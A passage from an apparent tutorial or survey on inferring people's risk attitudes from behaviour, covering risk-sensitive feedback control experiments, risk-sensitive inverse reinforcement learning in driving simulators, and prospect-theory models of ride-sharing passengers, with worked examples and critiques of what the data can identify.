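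Longer episodes help the learner somewhat, even at one noise level. A risk-neutral expert with q = 2 has the same gain as the risk-averse expert on the last move, 0.67, but would correct only 0.73 of the deviation on the first, compared with 0.91 for the risk-averse expert. The learner can use this difference to tell the two apart only if it assumes that the penalty for a miss is the same after each move. A risk-neutral expert with a penalty of 9.33 per squared unit after the first move and 2 after the second would have the same gains as the risk-averse expert on both moves.

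The breakdown also happens at a smaller s, because the expectation has to be finite at every step. The limit on s falls from 2 with one move to about 1.17 with two.

### Six people and a virtual ball

In *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty*, Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2010) tested whether people behave like this. They had six volunteers steer a ball on a screen and varied the noise. The ball travelled 15 centimetres to a target line in one second while random forces pushed it sideways. The volunteers moved a robotic handle left or right to apply a sideways force of their own. They received one penalty, in points, for the square of the force they applied, added up over the second, and another for the square of the final miss. The screen showed both penalties, and the volunteers were told to keep the average total as low as possible.

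Each volunteer completed 350 trials in each of the four combinations of two noise levels and two penalties for control. Without intervention, the final miss was five times as large under high noise as under low noise. Using the last 250 trials of each combination, Nagengast and colleagues estimated how strongly the force at 0.9 seconds depended on the ball's position and velocity 150 milliseconds earlier. The 150-millisecond gap allows for reaction time. The coefficient on position corresponds to k.

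A risk-neutral controller would have the same coefficient at both noise levels. In the experiment, the coefficient was higher under high noise. It fell when the penalty on control was larger, as it should for both risk-neutral and risk-averse experts. The rise with noise was statistically significant for five of the six volunteers when the penalty was small and for four when it was large. The coefficient on velocity did not change significantly, but simulations of a risk-averse controller predict only a small change.

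The volunteers' control costs show the same pattern. For a risk-neutral controller, control should make up the same share of total cost at any noise level. Five of the six volunteers raised that share under high noise when the penalty on control was low, and four did when it was high. They took on more control cost, which they could choose, to reduce a cost they could not predict. Simulations with their estimated risk parameters imply that this raised their average total cost.

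With only two noise levels, any rise in gain yields a positive θ, so the fit alone is a weak test. Nagengast and colleagues therefore estimated each person's risk parameter separately under the two penalties on control. The two estimates agreed for five of the six people. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and all the data come from one task.

### Other explanations for the higher gain

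Nagengast and colleagues considered several explanations that do not involve risk. One was that the volunteers had not fully adapted to a change in how hand position translated into force. The researchers had made this change between noise levels so that people would move their hands about equally far in both, which kept physical effort and tremor from differing much. But people who began with one setting behaved no differently in their first 15 trials from those who reached it after the other, although this comparison had only three people in each group. Another explanation was that people wanted the ball to hit the line at a right angle, but their interventions made such impacts less common. Finally, poor eyesight and slow reactions might make a risk-neutral person look cautious, but in simulations with realistic sensory noise and delay, the noise level had almost no effect on the gain.

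The assumption that people felt the costs as displayed is harder to test. Nagengast and colleagues acknowledge that risk sensitivity depends on the scale used to measure costs, as it did in the gambles on single prizes. They assume the volunteers adopted the quadratic penalty, and point out that a penalty that levels off for large misses would make people look risk-seeking, the opposite of what they found.

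A penalty that grows *faster* than the square is a more serious rival. Return to the single move, and consider a risk-neutral expert who pays 0.95x′² + 0.175x′⁴ for a miss. Averaging the fourth power over the disturbance gives

E[(m + w)⁴] = m⁴ + 6sm² + 3s²

so for small deviations the effective weight on m² is 0.95 + 1.05s, which rises with the noise. This expert's gain is 0.51 at s = 0.1 and 0.67 at s = 1, just like that of our risk-averse expert. Comparing two prices of control would not separate them either, because the effective weight does not depend on that price. A third noise level would: at s = 1.8 this expert corrects 0.74 of a small deviation, and the risk-averse one 0.91.

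An even more carefully shaped penalty could match the small-deviation gains at every noise level below the breakdown. But when the ball is far from the target, the expert with that penalty would respond differently, because the risk-averse expert's correction grows in proportion to the distance and the other expert's grows faster. Demonstrations can therefore separate the two in principle, but the learner has to examine the shape of the response as well as its average slope. The experiment rules out only the standard model, with risk neutrality and quadratic costs, which most of the volunteers did not fit.

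Even if the costs are right, θ may not measure a dislike of variable costs. Nagengast and colleagues observe that a controller designed to cope with errors in its model of the dynamics behaves like a risk-averse one. The imaginary opponent would then represent everything the person might have misunderstood about the ball. Someone who distrusts their predictions and someone who hates large losses could have the same gain at every noise level.

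We also shouldn't expect θ to carry over to other tasks. In *Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off* (2011), Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert let people choose between a fixed physical effort and a gamble that might demand more or less, and most of them were risk-seeking.

### Inferring the costs as well

Nagengast and colleagues displayed the costs so that they would not have to estimate them. They suggested that methods for inferring people's cost functions from movement, which control theorists call inverse optimal control, would be a promising next step. There still seems to be no published method that infers both the costs and θ for a controller with an exponential-quadratic objective. Recent work is about designing such controllers. For example, *Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Covariance Steering* (2026) derives controllers that bring the spread of the state to a chosen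 value.

Researchers are actively studying the inverse problem for *risk-neutral* controllers with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Problem with Poisson Jumps* (2026) shows that different cost weights can produce the same gain when sudden jumps disturb the system. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) describes every combination of cost parameters consistent with the observed behaviour of several players. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) gives conditions under which noiseless trajectories determine both the dynamics and the costs, once the learner has fixed the overall size of the control cost, which is the same choice of unit as setting r = 1.

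A risk-neutral method applied to our risk-averse expert at a single noise level would return q̂ as the value of q. In the one-move problem, the learner could instead run the method separately at three or more noise levels and plot 1/q̂ against s. A flat line means the expert is risk-neutral, a falling line gives θ and q, and a curve means the model is wrong. With many moves, the relation is no longer a straight line, and the learner would have to fit the whole backward calculation.

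*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) studies a one-step linear-quadratic problem and assumes the costs are known. Instead of a single θ, it infers the risk envelope of a coherent risk measure. In a simulation with ten state variables, about 20 well-chosen states were enough to recover the envelope closely.

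## Ten drivers in a simulator, modelled with coherent risk measures

In a model with the parameter θ, an expert responds to the size of a cost, whatever event causes it. But a driver following another car may be wary of sudden braking and hardly think about sudden acceleration. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017) proposed a model that can express such differences in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*. They assumed only that the expert minimises some coherent risk measure, and tried to infer that measure's risk envelope, the set of distributions over which the expert takes the worst case. Singh, Lacotte, Majumdar and Pavone then extended the method in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* and tested it on ten people in a driving simulator.

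### What the axioms mean for a learner

Two of the four axioms for a coherent risk measure ρ, one about adding a constant to a cost and the other about scaling it, together imply that ρ(λZ + a) = λρ(Z) + a for any random cost Z, constant a and positive number λ. Multiplying all of an expert's costs by λ and adding a constant therefore doesn't change which action has the lowest risk. This was not true of the expert steering the ball. With a coherent risk measure, the learner can choose any unit of cost and still compare two experts' envelopes directly. But the model cannot describe people who become more cautious as the stakes grow, or bolder after collecting a prize, as the expert in pair A did.

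The expert is risk-neutral if the envelope contains only the true distribution, and plans for the worst outcome if it contains every distribution.

An envelope can also represent doubt about the odds. Majumdar and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. People who will win $10 for drawing a red ball prefer the urn with known contents, and they still prefer it when black wins instead. No single estimate of the share of red balls in the unknown urn explains both choices. But both make sense if people think that share could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent and plan for the worst. They then value a draw from the unknown urn at $4, whichever colour wins, and a draw from the known urn at $5.

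### How one demonstration cuts the envelope

Suppose a driver is following a leader who will either carry on or brake. The driver chooses how many extra car lengths u to leave between them. If the leader carries on, the penalty is u², because the driver has fallen behind. If the leader brakes, the penalty is (4 − u)², because a small gap is dangerous. A driver who assigned a single probability v to braking would choose u = 4v to minimise the expected penalty.

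Suppose this driver's envelope contains every v from 0.1 to 0.25. Braking is the worse outcome at small gaps, so the driver plans for v = 0.25 and leaves one car length. The learner is given the two costs but not the envelope, so it starts by allowing every v from 0 to 1.

In general, write g(x, u) for the list of costs that action u would bring in state x, one for each outcome. After observing the action u*, the learner takes three steps:

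1. Among the distributions it has not yet ruled out, it looks for those under which u* would minimise the expected cost. At u*, the slope of the expected cost must be zero. (If u* is already the largest or smallest action possible, the slope may also point beyond the limit.)
2. Of these distributions, it finds the one with the highest expected cost, τ′. Because u* is known, the costs and slopes are just numbers, so this is a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that a computer can solve quickly.
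3. It rules out every distribution v for which the expected cost g(x, u*)·v exceeds τ′.

The learner cannot rule out any part of the true envelope this way. When the expert chooses optimally, some mixture of the expert's own worst-case distributions makes the slope zero, so step 1 includes that mixture. The expert's worst-case cost is therefore at most τ′, and by definition no distribution in the envelope gives a cost above the worst case. The remaining distributions lie in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary.

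In our example, a gap of one car length is optimal only if v = 0.25, which gives an expected cost of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3. The learner rules out every v for which 1 + 8v exceeds 3, leaving those from 0 to 0.25. With more than two outcomes, many distributions may pass step 1. The learner then uses the most pessimistic of them, so it may rule out too few.

The learner would find out nothing about the lower end of the envelope however often the driver repeated this choice. To find the lower end, the learner needs a situation in which carrying on is the worse outcome. Suppose the driver does not know the way and the cars are nearing a junction, where losing the leader would add 20 to the cost. The driver now plans for v = 0.1 and leaves a gap of 0.4. The same calculation gives τ′ = 19.44 and rules out every v below 0.1, so the learner has found the whole envelope.

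The gap on the open road implies a braking probability of 0.25 and the gap at the junction implies 0.1, so these two demonstrations also show that the driver does not plan with a single probability. A risk-neutral learner that knew the costs could not fit both choices.

### A guarantee about predictions

Singh and colleagues prove that, as the number of demonstrations grows without limit, a learner that makes these cuts will predict the expert's actions exactly. The theorem has several conditions:

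- Every demonstration is optimal, and the demonstrated states come arbitrarily close to every state in some bounded, convex region.
- For each outcome, the cost is strictly convex in the action and changes continuously with the state.
- For each outcome, the actions that keep the cost below any given level form a bounded set.

The proof first shows that, after each cut, the remaining envelope predicts the latest demonstration exactly. The envelopes shrink towards a limit. Because of strict convexity, there is only one best action, and it changes continuously as the envelope shrinks and the state varies. Every state in the region lies close to demonstrated ones, so the limiting envelope predicts the right action throughout the region.

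The theorem does not guarantee that the limiting envelope is the true one, or that predictions made with it are correct outside the region where the learner saw demonstrations. Suppose the cost of losing the leader never rises above 5 in the demonstrations. The driver leaves one car length every time, so the learner's envelope remains 0 to 0.25, and all its predictions are correct for costs up to 5. But at the junction, where the cost is 20, the learner plans for v = 0 and predicts no extra gap instead of 0.4.

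Singh and colleagues also leave open whether the theorem holds when costs are not convex, though even then the learner never rules out any part of the true envelope.

Optimality is a demanding condition for human drivers. If our driver once leaves a gap of 0.2 by mistake, the learner rules out every probability above 0.05, and no later demonstration can restore those distributions. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that a driver whose attitude to risk changes partway through causes a similar problem.

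### When the costs are unknown too

If the learner does not know the costs, it has to assume something about their form. Singh and colleagues write the cost as a weighted sum of known features, such as danger and delay. The weights c(h) are unknown but non-negative. The scale of the cost does not affect choices, so we can make the weights add up to one.

The expected cost now contains products of two unknowns, the probability v(j) of outcome j and the weight c(h) of feature h. This prevents the learner from using a linear programme directly. Singh and colleagues replace each product with a single new variable,

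z(j, h) = v(j)·c(h)

and the problem becomes linear again. The learner makes its cuts in the space of matrices z. It can predict actions from the remaining matrices without ever separating v from c, but it needs to separate them if it wants to combine, say, the same attitude to risk with new costs.

Because the weights add up to one, each row of z adds up to a probability. Because the probabilities add up to one, each column adds up to a weight. For example, suppose the driver plans with a 0.4 probability of braking, and gives danger a weight of 0.7 and delay a weight of 0.3. Then z is:

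| | Danger | Delay | Row sum: v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader brakes | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Leader carries on | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Column sum: c | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

A matrix made by multiplying one list of numbers by another has rank one, which means its rows are multiples of each other. For a two-by-two matrix, we can check this by comparing the products along the diagonals, which are equal here (0.28 × 0.18 = 0.12 × 0.42).

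The linear programme does not require the matrix to have rank one, because that constraint would make the problem non-convex. It could therefore return a matrix with 0.40 and 0 in the braking row and 0.30 and 0.30 in the other row. The row and column sums are the same as before, but the products along the diagonals are 0.12 and 0. In this matrix, danger gets all the weight if the leader brakes and half the weight if the leader carries on, so no single set of weights can produce it.

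The two matrices can give different predictions. Suppose braking brings 10 units of danger and no delay, and carrying on brings 5 units of delay and no danger. The expected cost is 3.7 under the matrix in the table and 5.5 under the other one, but a learner that extracts v and c from the row and column sums will compute 3.7 in both cases.

The separation is exact if the learner has found the true set of matrices and every vertex of that set has rank one. Since the learner can't count on this, Singh and colleagues suggest checking that the vertices are close to rank one and that the weights extracted from different vertices agree.

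We need both checks, because the matrices may all have rank one and still leave the weights undetermined. If the leader never causes delay by braking or danger by carrying on, the driver's choices depend only on the entries 0.28 and 0.18. A driver who expects braking with probability 0.7 and gives danger a weight of 0.4 has the same two entries, and so makes the same choices. The learner also can't rule out two rank-one matrices with opposite weights, one with all its weight on delay after braking and the other with all its weight on danger when the leader carries on. To separate probability from weight, the learner has to see situations in which the same feature matters under more than one outcome.

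Singh and colleagues tested whether their method could separate values from risk aversion, using a simulated expert in a linear system with ten state variables, five controls and three possible disturbances. The cost was a weighted sum of three randomly generated quadratic features. After 200 demonstrations, the estimated weights clustered near the true ones, and the estimated envelope was close to the true one. They show this in plots but don't report numerical errors. The test shows that the method can work when the expert follows the model exactly, which human drivers may not do.

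### Preparing and reacting

Driving involves a sequence of decisions, which Majumdar and colleagues model by dividing time into "prepare" and "react" phases. In the model, the leader begins a new manoeuvre at regular intervals. Before each one, the driver prepares without knowing what the leader will do. Once it begins, the driver knows the manoeuvre and reacts, and nothing is uncertain until the next prepare phase.

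The driver faces no uncertainty in the react phases, so their actions there reflect their costs and not their attitude to risk, just as the choice between 6+6 and 11+2 depended only on reward. The learner first infers the cost weights from these phases with an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning method. It uses these weights to calculate how the driver would have reacted to the manoeuvres that did not occur. It then makes a cut in the envelope using the whole period, including the preparation.

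Majumdar and colleagues tried this on ten people who used a joystick to follow a leader on a screen. The leader changed speed or direction at random every two seconds. The learner was trained on one minute of data per person and tested on another. It predicted the distance to the leader better than a risk-neutral model for eight of the ten, by about 30 per cent in the best case. One cautious participant dropped back before each change and then closed in again, which the risk-neutral model failed to predict.

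For participant 9, however, the risk-sensitive model's error was twice as large, 11.6 against 5.6. Because of this one participant, the average errors over all ten were almost equal, at 5.9 and 6.0. The inferred envelope for participant 9 covered nearly every distribution, and Majumdar and colleagues suggest the learner may have needed more data. Since the learner starts with every distribution and removes some, too little data makes a driver look extremely cautious. In our example, the learner would predict a gap of two car lengths before seeing any demonstrations.

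Singh and colleagues changed the model for their simulator study. Their driver looks two manoeuvres ahead and evaluates risk in stages:

ρ(C₁ + ρ(C₂))

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages, and the inner risk is recalculated for each manoeuvre the leader might make first. With this change, the learner can no longer work out the driver's plans for unobserved manoeuvres separately, because each plan depends on further plans, and the resulting equations are not linear. Singh and colleagues therefore gave up making cuts and used maximum likelihood. They described the envelope by a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each manoeuvre. They then searched for the limits and cost weights that made the observed driving most probable, assuming softmax choice.

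The softmax model allows for mistakes, but it loses the convergence theorem and the guarantee that the estimate contains the true envelope. It also no longer treats the react phases separately. The learner instead fits the costs and the envelope together to whole stretches of driving, so an error in one can compensate for an error in the other.

### The simulator study

The participants sat at a steering wheel and pedals and followed an "erratic driver". They were told to stay as close behind as possible without colliding. Every 1.5 seconds the leader chose at random to do nothing, accelerate, brake or change lanes, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The participants knew the four manoeuvres and the timing but not the probabilities. They had about a minute to get used to the simulator, then drove for one minute to provide training data and another to provide test data.

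Singh and colleagues compared their risk-sensitive model with a risk-neutral one that used the leader's true probabilities. Both models had a planning horizon of two manoeuvres and used the same six features, including closeness to the leader, falling behind, difference in speed and abrupt changes in acceleration. They fitted the cost weights separately for each model and driver, then divided the test data into 51 segments of 1.5 seconds and compared the predicted path with the actual one in each.

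The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance to the leader better for all ten drivers. The improvement ranged from 2.6 per cent for driver 4 to 22.0 per cent for driver 2, and averaged 10.6 per cent. The model also predicted the difference in speed better for nine of the ten drivers, by up to 23.1 per cent.

Driver 2 was the most cautious and kept about six car lengths behind the leader. The inferred envelope put the leader's probability of braking between 0.5 and 0.85, when the true probability was 0.3. In one test segment, the gap shrank to less than four car lengths and the driver braked. The risk-sensitive model predicted braking with a probability of about 0.89, while the risk-neutral model spread its predictions widely and favoured paths that would have reduced the gap further. The risk-neutral model did clearly better in four segments, all with the cars five or six lengths apart.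 In some of these, the risk-sensitive model predicted braking about 1.5 seconds too early. For avoiding collisions, these mistakes matter less than failing to predict braking at close range.

Driver 4 stayed about three car lengths behind, and the inferred envelope was narrow and not tilted towards any manoeuvre. The two models predicted this driver's behaviour about equally well, as expected for a risk-neutral driver.

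Driver 5 is harder to interpret. The inferred envelope gave a very low probability to the leader braking and allowed a wide range of probabilities for the leader accelerating, yet Driver 5 often braked in advance. Singh and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about whether the leader would accelerate. It isn't obvious why that uncertainty would make the driver brake, because a leader who accelerates moves away from the car behind.

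The two models also disagree about what driver 5 cares about. These are four of the six inferred cost weights for drivers 2 and 5:

| Feature | Driver 2, risk-sensitive | Driver 2, risk-neutral | Driver 5, risk-sensitive | Driver 5, risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too close to the leader | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Falling behind | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Difference in speed | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
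| Abrupt changes in acceleration | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

For driver 5, the weight on falling behind is 8.5 times the weight on being too close under the risk-sensitive model, but only 1.2 times under the risk-neutral one. A car using these weights would trade safety against closeness very differently depending on which model they came from. The risk-sensitive model predicts better, which favours its weights but doesn't establish that they are right, because nobody knows the driver's true weights.

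Singh and colleagues take the similar weights for driver 2 as evidence that changing the costs cannot replace a risk measure. The weights hardly differ, except that the small weight on closeness doubles, but the predictions improve by 22 per cent. This is good evidence against modelling driver 2 as a risk-neutral driver who knows the true probabilities and has costs built from these features. A risk-neutral model with a richer set of features might still have predicted as well.

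The results for sideways position make the source of the improvement less clear. Singh and colleagues say that the main risk came from the leader's acceleration and braking, so they expected less benefit in predicting sideways position. The errors were small for both models, between 0.19 and 0.42 metres, but the risk-sensitive model reduced them by 11.0 per cent on average, slightly more than it reduced the errors in distance. Even for driver 4, who was risk-neutral, the reduction was 12.0 per cent. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model's freedom to adjust the probability of each manoeuvre, including lane changes, and not from modelling caution about a collision.

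### Narrower than a general decision process

Both driving models assume that the leader picks from a short list of manoeuvres at known times and ignores the driver behind. In a general Markov decision process, the expert's actions can change the probabilities of what happens next, and there may never be a long enough break in the uncertainty for a react phase. Majumdar and colleagues put a countdown to the next manoeuvre on the screen. They say that without it, cautious people might have kept a constant large distance instead of dropping back periodically. The simulator study also restricts each driver to 15 possible control sequences for the first stage and 5 for the second, which the researchers derived from that driver's training data.

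Evaluating risk in stages also differs from evaluating the risk of the whole return. The commuter's car journey takes 30 minutes on a clear road and 70 in a jam, with jams one morning in five. If the commuter plans two independent journeys and uses CVaR at α = 0.2, applying it to the total gives 108 minutes, because two jams in a row are rare. Applying it in stages gives 140, as if both journeys were certain to meet a jam. A learner that assumes the wrong method will misjudge how cautious the commuter is, even if it is given all the costs.

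### Caution or a mistaken belief

An envelope reflects both how a person treats known odds and what the person believes the odds to be. Driver 2 might have known that the leader brakes 30 per cent of the time and planned for worse, or might have expected the leader to brake most of the time.

The inferred numbers suggest that belief played some part. Taken literally, driver 2's envelope from 0.5 to 0.85 means that the driver would pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the leader brakes at the next opportunity. Someone who knew the true odds and disliked risk would pay no more than 30 cents. CVaR at the true odds could not produce this envelope, because its envelope includes the true probability for every value of α.

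Singh and colleagues present the combination of risk and uncertainty about the odds as an advantage, since both affect how people drive. It is an advantage for predicting the same driver on the same road. But if driver 2 learned the leader's true habits, he or she would correct any mistaken belief about them and still dislike risk as much as before, so a learner that can't tell the two apart can't predict how driver 2 would then drive. The same problem arises with investors, because their expectations about returns can look like an attitude to risk.

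Singh and colleagues compare their model only with a risk-neutral driver who uses the true probabilities, which the participants did not know. It would have been useful to compare it also with a risk-neutral driver who has a single, possibly wrong, belief about the leader. If a single belief had predicted driver 2 as well as the full envelope did, there would be little reason to infer risk aversion. The single-belief explanation would be less plausible if a driver's choices implied different probabilities for the same event depending on which outcome would be worse, as in our example of the driver on the open road and at the junction.

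### Later work

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) returned to making cuts in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. To avoid demonstrations that rule out nothing new, their learner controls the leading car and picks manoeuvres likely to provoke informative responses. This made learning faster and more consistent in simulations with artificial experts.

Chen and colleagues also had people follow a car in a driving simulator, but did not compare the two ways of choosing manoeuvres with human drivers, because participants tended to change their driving style between runs. For one participant, a single stretch of about four seconds, spent closing in on the car ahead at high speed, determined most of the envelope. They call this participant risk-seeking, but they infer that the participant thought the car ahead was unlikely to brake, which could equally be a confident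 belief rather than an appetite for risk.

More recent papers on inferring attitudes to risk, including *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* and *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), still cite this line of work. Chen and colleagues point out that all the versions they build on treat the envelope as fixed, although people reassess risk as they watch what happens. A driver who relaxes after ten uneventful minutes may dislike risk as much as before but have a better idea of how often the leader brakes.

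## Ride-sharing passengers, modelled with prospect theory

When demand is high, ride-sharing companies multiply their fares, and passengers can either pay more or wait for the price to fall. Someone who regards the ordinary fare as normal may feel the extra charge as a loss. The coherent risk measures in the driving studies cannot represent this, because adding a constant to every cost never changes which option they rank best. Prospect theory can represent it. In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) built a learner that infers the theory's parameters from a sequence of decisions, and tested it on simulated passengers facing real fares.

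### An agent that overreacts to bad surprises

Q-learning is a standard way for an agent to learn by trial and error how good each action is. After taking action a in state s, the agent compares what happened with what it expected:

y = r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)

A positive y is a pleasant surprise. A risk-neutral agent then changes Q(s, a) by a small multiple of y. Ratliff and Mazumdar's agent changes it by a small multiple of v(y), where v is the value function of prospect theory:

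v(y) = k₊y^α for gains and v(y) = −k₋(−y)^η for losses

The ratio λ = k₋/k₊ measures loss aversion. Exponents below 1 make the agent risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses, as people usually are in experiments with single decisions.

Suppose a passenger can ride now for a reward of 4.5, or wait one period and then ride. After the wait, the ride is worth 8 if the fare has fallen and 2 if it hasn't, with equal probability. Let both exponents be 1 and λ be 2, and ignore discounting. If the passenger starts by valuing the wait at its average of 5, the surprises are +3 and −3. The passenger treats them as +3 and −6, so the estimate drifts down. It settles at 4, where the surprises of +4 and −2 count as +4 and −4, which cancel. The passenger therefore prefers to ride now, although a risk-neutral passenger would wait.

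In general, Q settles where the average of v(y) is zero. With exponents of 1, this is the same as multiplying the odds of the bad outcome by λ and taking an ordinary average. Here the odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, so a risk-neutral passenger who believed the fare had a two-in-three chance of staying high would also value the wait at 4. The driving studies had the same difficulty separating caution from a mistaken belief.

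The passenger in this model compares each outcome with their own current estimate, so the reference point moves with experience. Textbook prospect theory uses a fixed reference point and also distorts probabilities with a separate function, which this model lacks. If nothing is uncertain, the passenger is no longer surprised by outcomes once they have learned, so v has no effect on behaviour and choices depend only on the reward, as they do under expected utility.

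### How the learner fits the parameters

The learner is given the passenger's actions and the states in which they were taken, and assumes that the passenger chooses by softmax over the values Q. It searches for the parameters of v that make those actions most probable. Improving a guess requires calculating how a small change in each parameter would change Q. This calculation is awkward because Q appears on both sides of the equation that defines it.

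Ratliff and Mazumdar differentiate the whole equation. For a parameter ψ of v, the derivative D(s, a) of Q(s, a) satisfies

E[∂v/∂ψ + v′(y) · (γD(s′, b*) − D(s, a))] = 0

where b* is the best action in the next state. The learner can solve this by starting with any guess for D and applying the equation repeatedly. In our example, the first term is −1 for λ, because the loss of 2 happens half the time. The average slope v′ is 1.5, so D is −1/1.5, or about −0.67. Raising λ from 2 to 2.1 lowers the value of waiting by about 0.07, which makes an immediate ride more likely.

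When the exponents are below 1, v is infinitely steep at zero and the derivative may not exist, so Ratliff and Mazumdar smooth v slightly around that point. They prove that Q then has a derivative for almost all parameter values, and that the repeated calculation converges to this derivative. They don't prove that the search finds the best parameters, so they start it from several random guesses.

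The method can also fit the discount factor and the softmax temperature, but in their experiments Ratliff and Mazumdar fixed them at 0.95 and 0.25 and set the reference point to zero. They also gave the learner the reward, so it had to infer only k₊, k₋, α and η, or a single risk parameter when v was exponential.

### A grid and a morning in Washington

The first experiment used a grid in which the agent moves in one of eight directions, but fails to move as intended 7 per cent of the time. One square gives a reward of 1 and another a reward of −1, and the agent can't leave either. Ratliff and Mazumdar simulated agents with five risk profiles, from risk-seeking to strongly loss-averse, and gave the learner 1,000 paths from each.

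For the second experiment, they modelled a trip of about 40 minutes across Washington, D.C., at 5 a.m. They used prices recorded every three minutes during two weeks of November 2016 to estimate how fares change. At 1.4 times the ordinary fare, for example, the price had a 35 per cent chance of falling by the next step and a 24 per cent chance of rising. Waiting has a fixed cost. The reward for riding is the passenger's satisfaction minus the fare, and satisfaction declines steadily with time. A passenger still waiting at the final step has to ride.

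Ratliff and Mazumdar used real fares and travel times but simulated the passengers' decisions. They set the values for the waiting penalty and the passengers' satisfaction themselves.

They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of each action. An error of 0.015 means the learner puts 1.5 percentage points of probability on the wrong actions in an average state.

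| Agent's value function | Learner's value function | Error on the grid | Error for the passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | Prospect theory | 0.015 to 0.047 | 0.006 to 0.013 |
| Prospect theory | Smoothed prospect theory | 0.015 | 0.007 to 0.011 |
| Smoothed prospect theory | Smoothed prospect theory | 0.010 to 0.013 | not reported |
| Exponential | Exponential | 0.0003 to 0.0022 | 0.0009 to 0.0014 |
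| Prospect theory | Exponential | 0.054 | not reported |

The predictions are accurate, but nearly all the evidence concerns behaviour. Ratliff and Mazumdar report that the learner recovered the agent's own value function in only one case, the one-parameter exponential function on the grid. With prospect theory, no amount of data would have let the learner recover all four parameters, because multiplying k₊ and k₋ by the same number multiplies v by that number and doesn't change the Q at which the average of v(y) is zero. The learner can at best find the ratio λ of k₊ and k₋.

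The last row of the table uses an exponential function, which is either concave everywhere or convex everywhere, so it can't represent someone who is cautious about gains and reckless about losses. The error was more than three times as large as with the correct form, but the learner still predicted the agent's most likely path correctly. Checking only the path would not have revealed that the model of risk was wrong.

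Ratliff and Mazumdar found that more loss-averse passengers were more likely to ride immediately, as in our example. Their results for the exponents are harder to use, because the text describes more risk-averse passengers as riding more often, but a caption describes them as riding less often. They kept only the grid in the journal version (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2020).

### Impatience or loss aversion

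Now suppose the learner doesn't know the reward. At a temperature of 0.25, the passenger rides immediately 88 per cent of the time, because riding is worth 4.5 and waiting 4. A risk-neutral passenger who dislikes waiting, at a cost of 1, would also value it at 4 and make the same choices. Any cost between 0 and 1 also fits these choices, with λ falling from 2 to 1 as the cost rises.

To separate these explanations, the learner needs to see how the passenger responds to a different amount of uncertainty. If the ride after the wait were certain to be worth 5, the loss-averse passenger would value waiting at 5 and usually wait, while the impatient one would still value waiting at 4 and ride.

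Ratliff and Mazumdar give the learner the reward, so they attribute any remaining caution to v. Liu, Wu and Liu (2019) took the opposite approach in *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They used personal reward functions to explain both risk-averse and risk-prone players in a task where each pump could cause a burst. The risk-prone player's reward depended mainly on the current number of pumps. The risk-averse player's depended on whether the previous trial had ended in a burst and on how trials had ended on average. These rewards are informative descriptions of behaviour, but one that includes past bursts may only reflect how strongly the player avoids bursts, so it would be risky to use it to measure what the player wants in a task without them.

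*Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020) addresses the harder problem of learning rewards when several agents follow cumulative prospect theory and reason about one another to a limited depth. The learner must also handle several trade-offs specific to prospect theory, in which a change in one parameter can offset a change in another.

### Loss aversion depends on the unit

In the textbook version of the theory, v applies directly to outcomes. Multiplying every reward by c then multiplies the value of each gain by c^α and the value of each loss by c^η. To keep losses in the same proportion to gains, we have to change λ to

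λ′ = λ · c^(α−η)

All values are then c^α times as large. If the temperature of the softmax also rises by a factor of c^α, no choice probability changes. (In Ratliff and Mazumdar's model the same λ′ works, but Q is in units of reward, so the temperature rises by a factor of c.)

For example, someone who thinks in dollars might have an α of 0.8, an η of 1 and a λ of 2.25. If we count the same money in ten-cent coins, c is 10 and λ falls to 1.42. If we count it in cents, c is 100 and λ falls to 0.90, which would normally indicate someone who cares less about losses than gains, even though nothing about the person has changed. A learner that infers the reward has to choose its unit arbitrarily, so when the exponents are unequal, its estimate of λ is arbitrary too.

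This differs from the exchange under entropic risk, where a larger unit of cost always required a different θ. If α equals η, λ is the same in every unit, so we can compare it between people. But the learner is then assuming that sensitivity falls off equally quickly for gains and losses, which needs separate evidence.

### One probability is not enough

Suppose a person accepts or rejects coin flips that pay a gain g or cost a loss l. With linear values, they accept when

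w₊(½) · g > λ · w₋(½) · l

where w₊ and w₋ are the weights they give to the probability of a gain and of a loss. The choices reveal only λ · w₋(½)/w₊(½). Someone with λ = 2 and equal weights behaves exactly like someone with λ = 1 who gives the loss a weight of 0.6 and the gain a weight of 0.3. The first person dislikes losing, while the second feels gains and losses equally but acts as if losing were more likely. If the odds changed to one in ten, they might behave quite differently.

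Gambles between a prize and nothing have a similar problem, as we saw with the expert who treated p as p². Observing choices at a second probability does not necessarily help. If w(p) is a power of p, these choices depend only on the ratio of its exponent to α, whatever the probabilities, so the learner again needs gambles between two prizes above zero.

### A shifted reference point

If our passenger counts a surprise as a gain only when it exceeds some amount y₀, Q settles where

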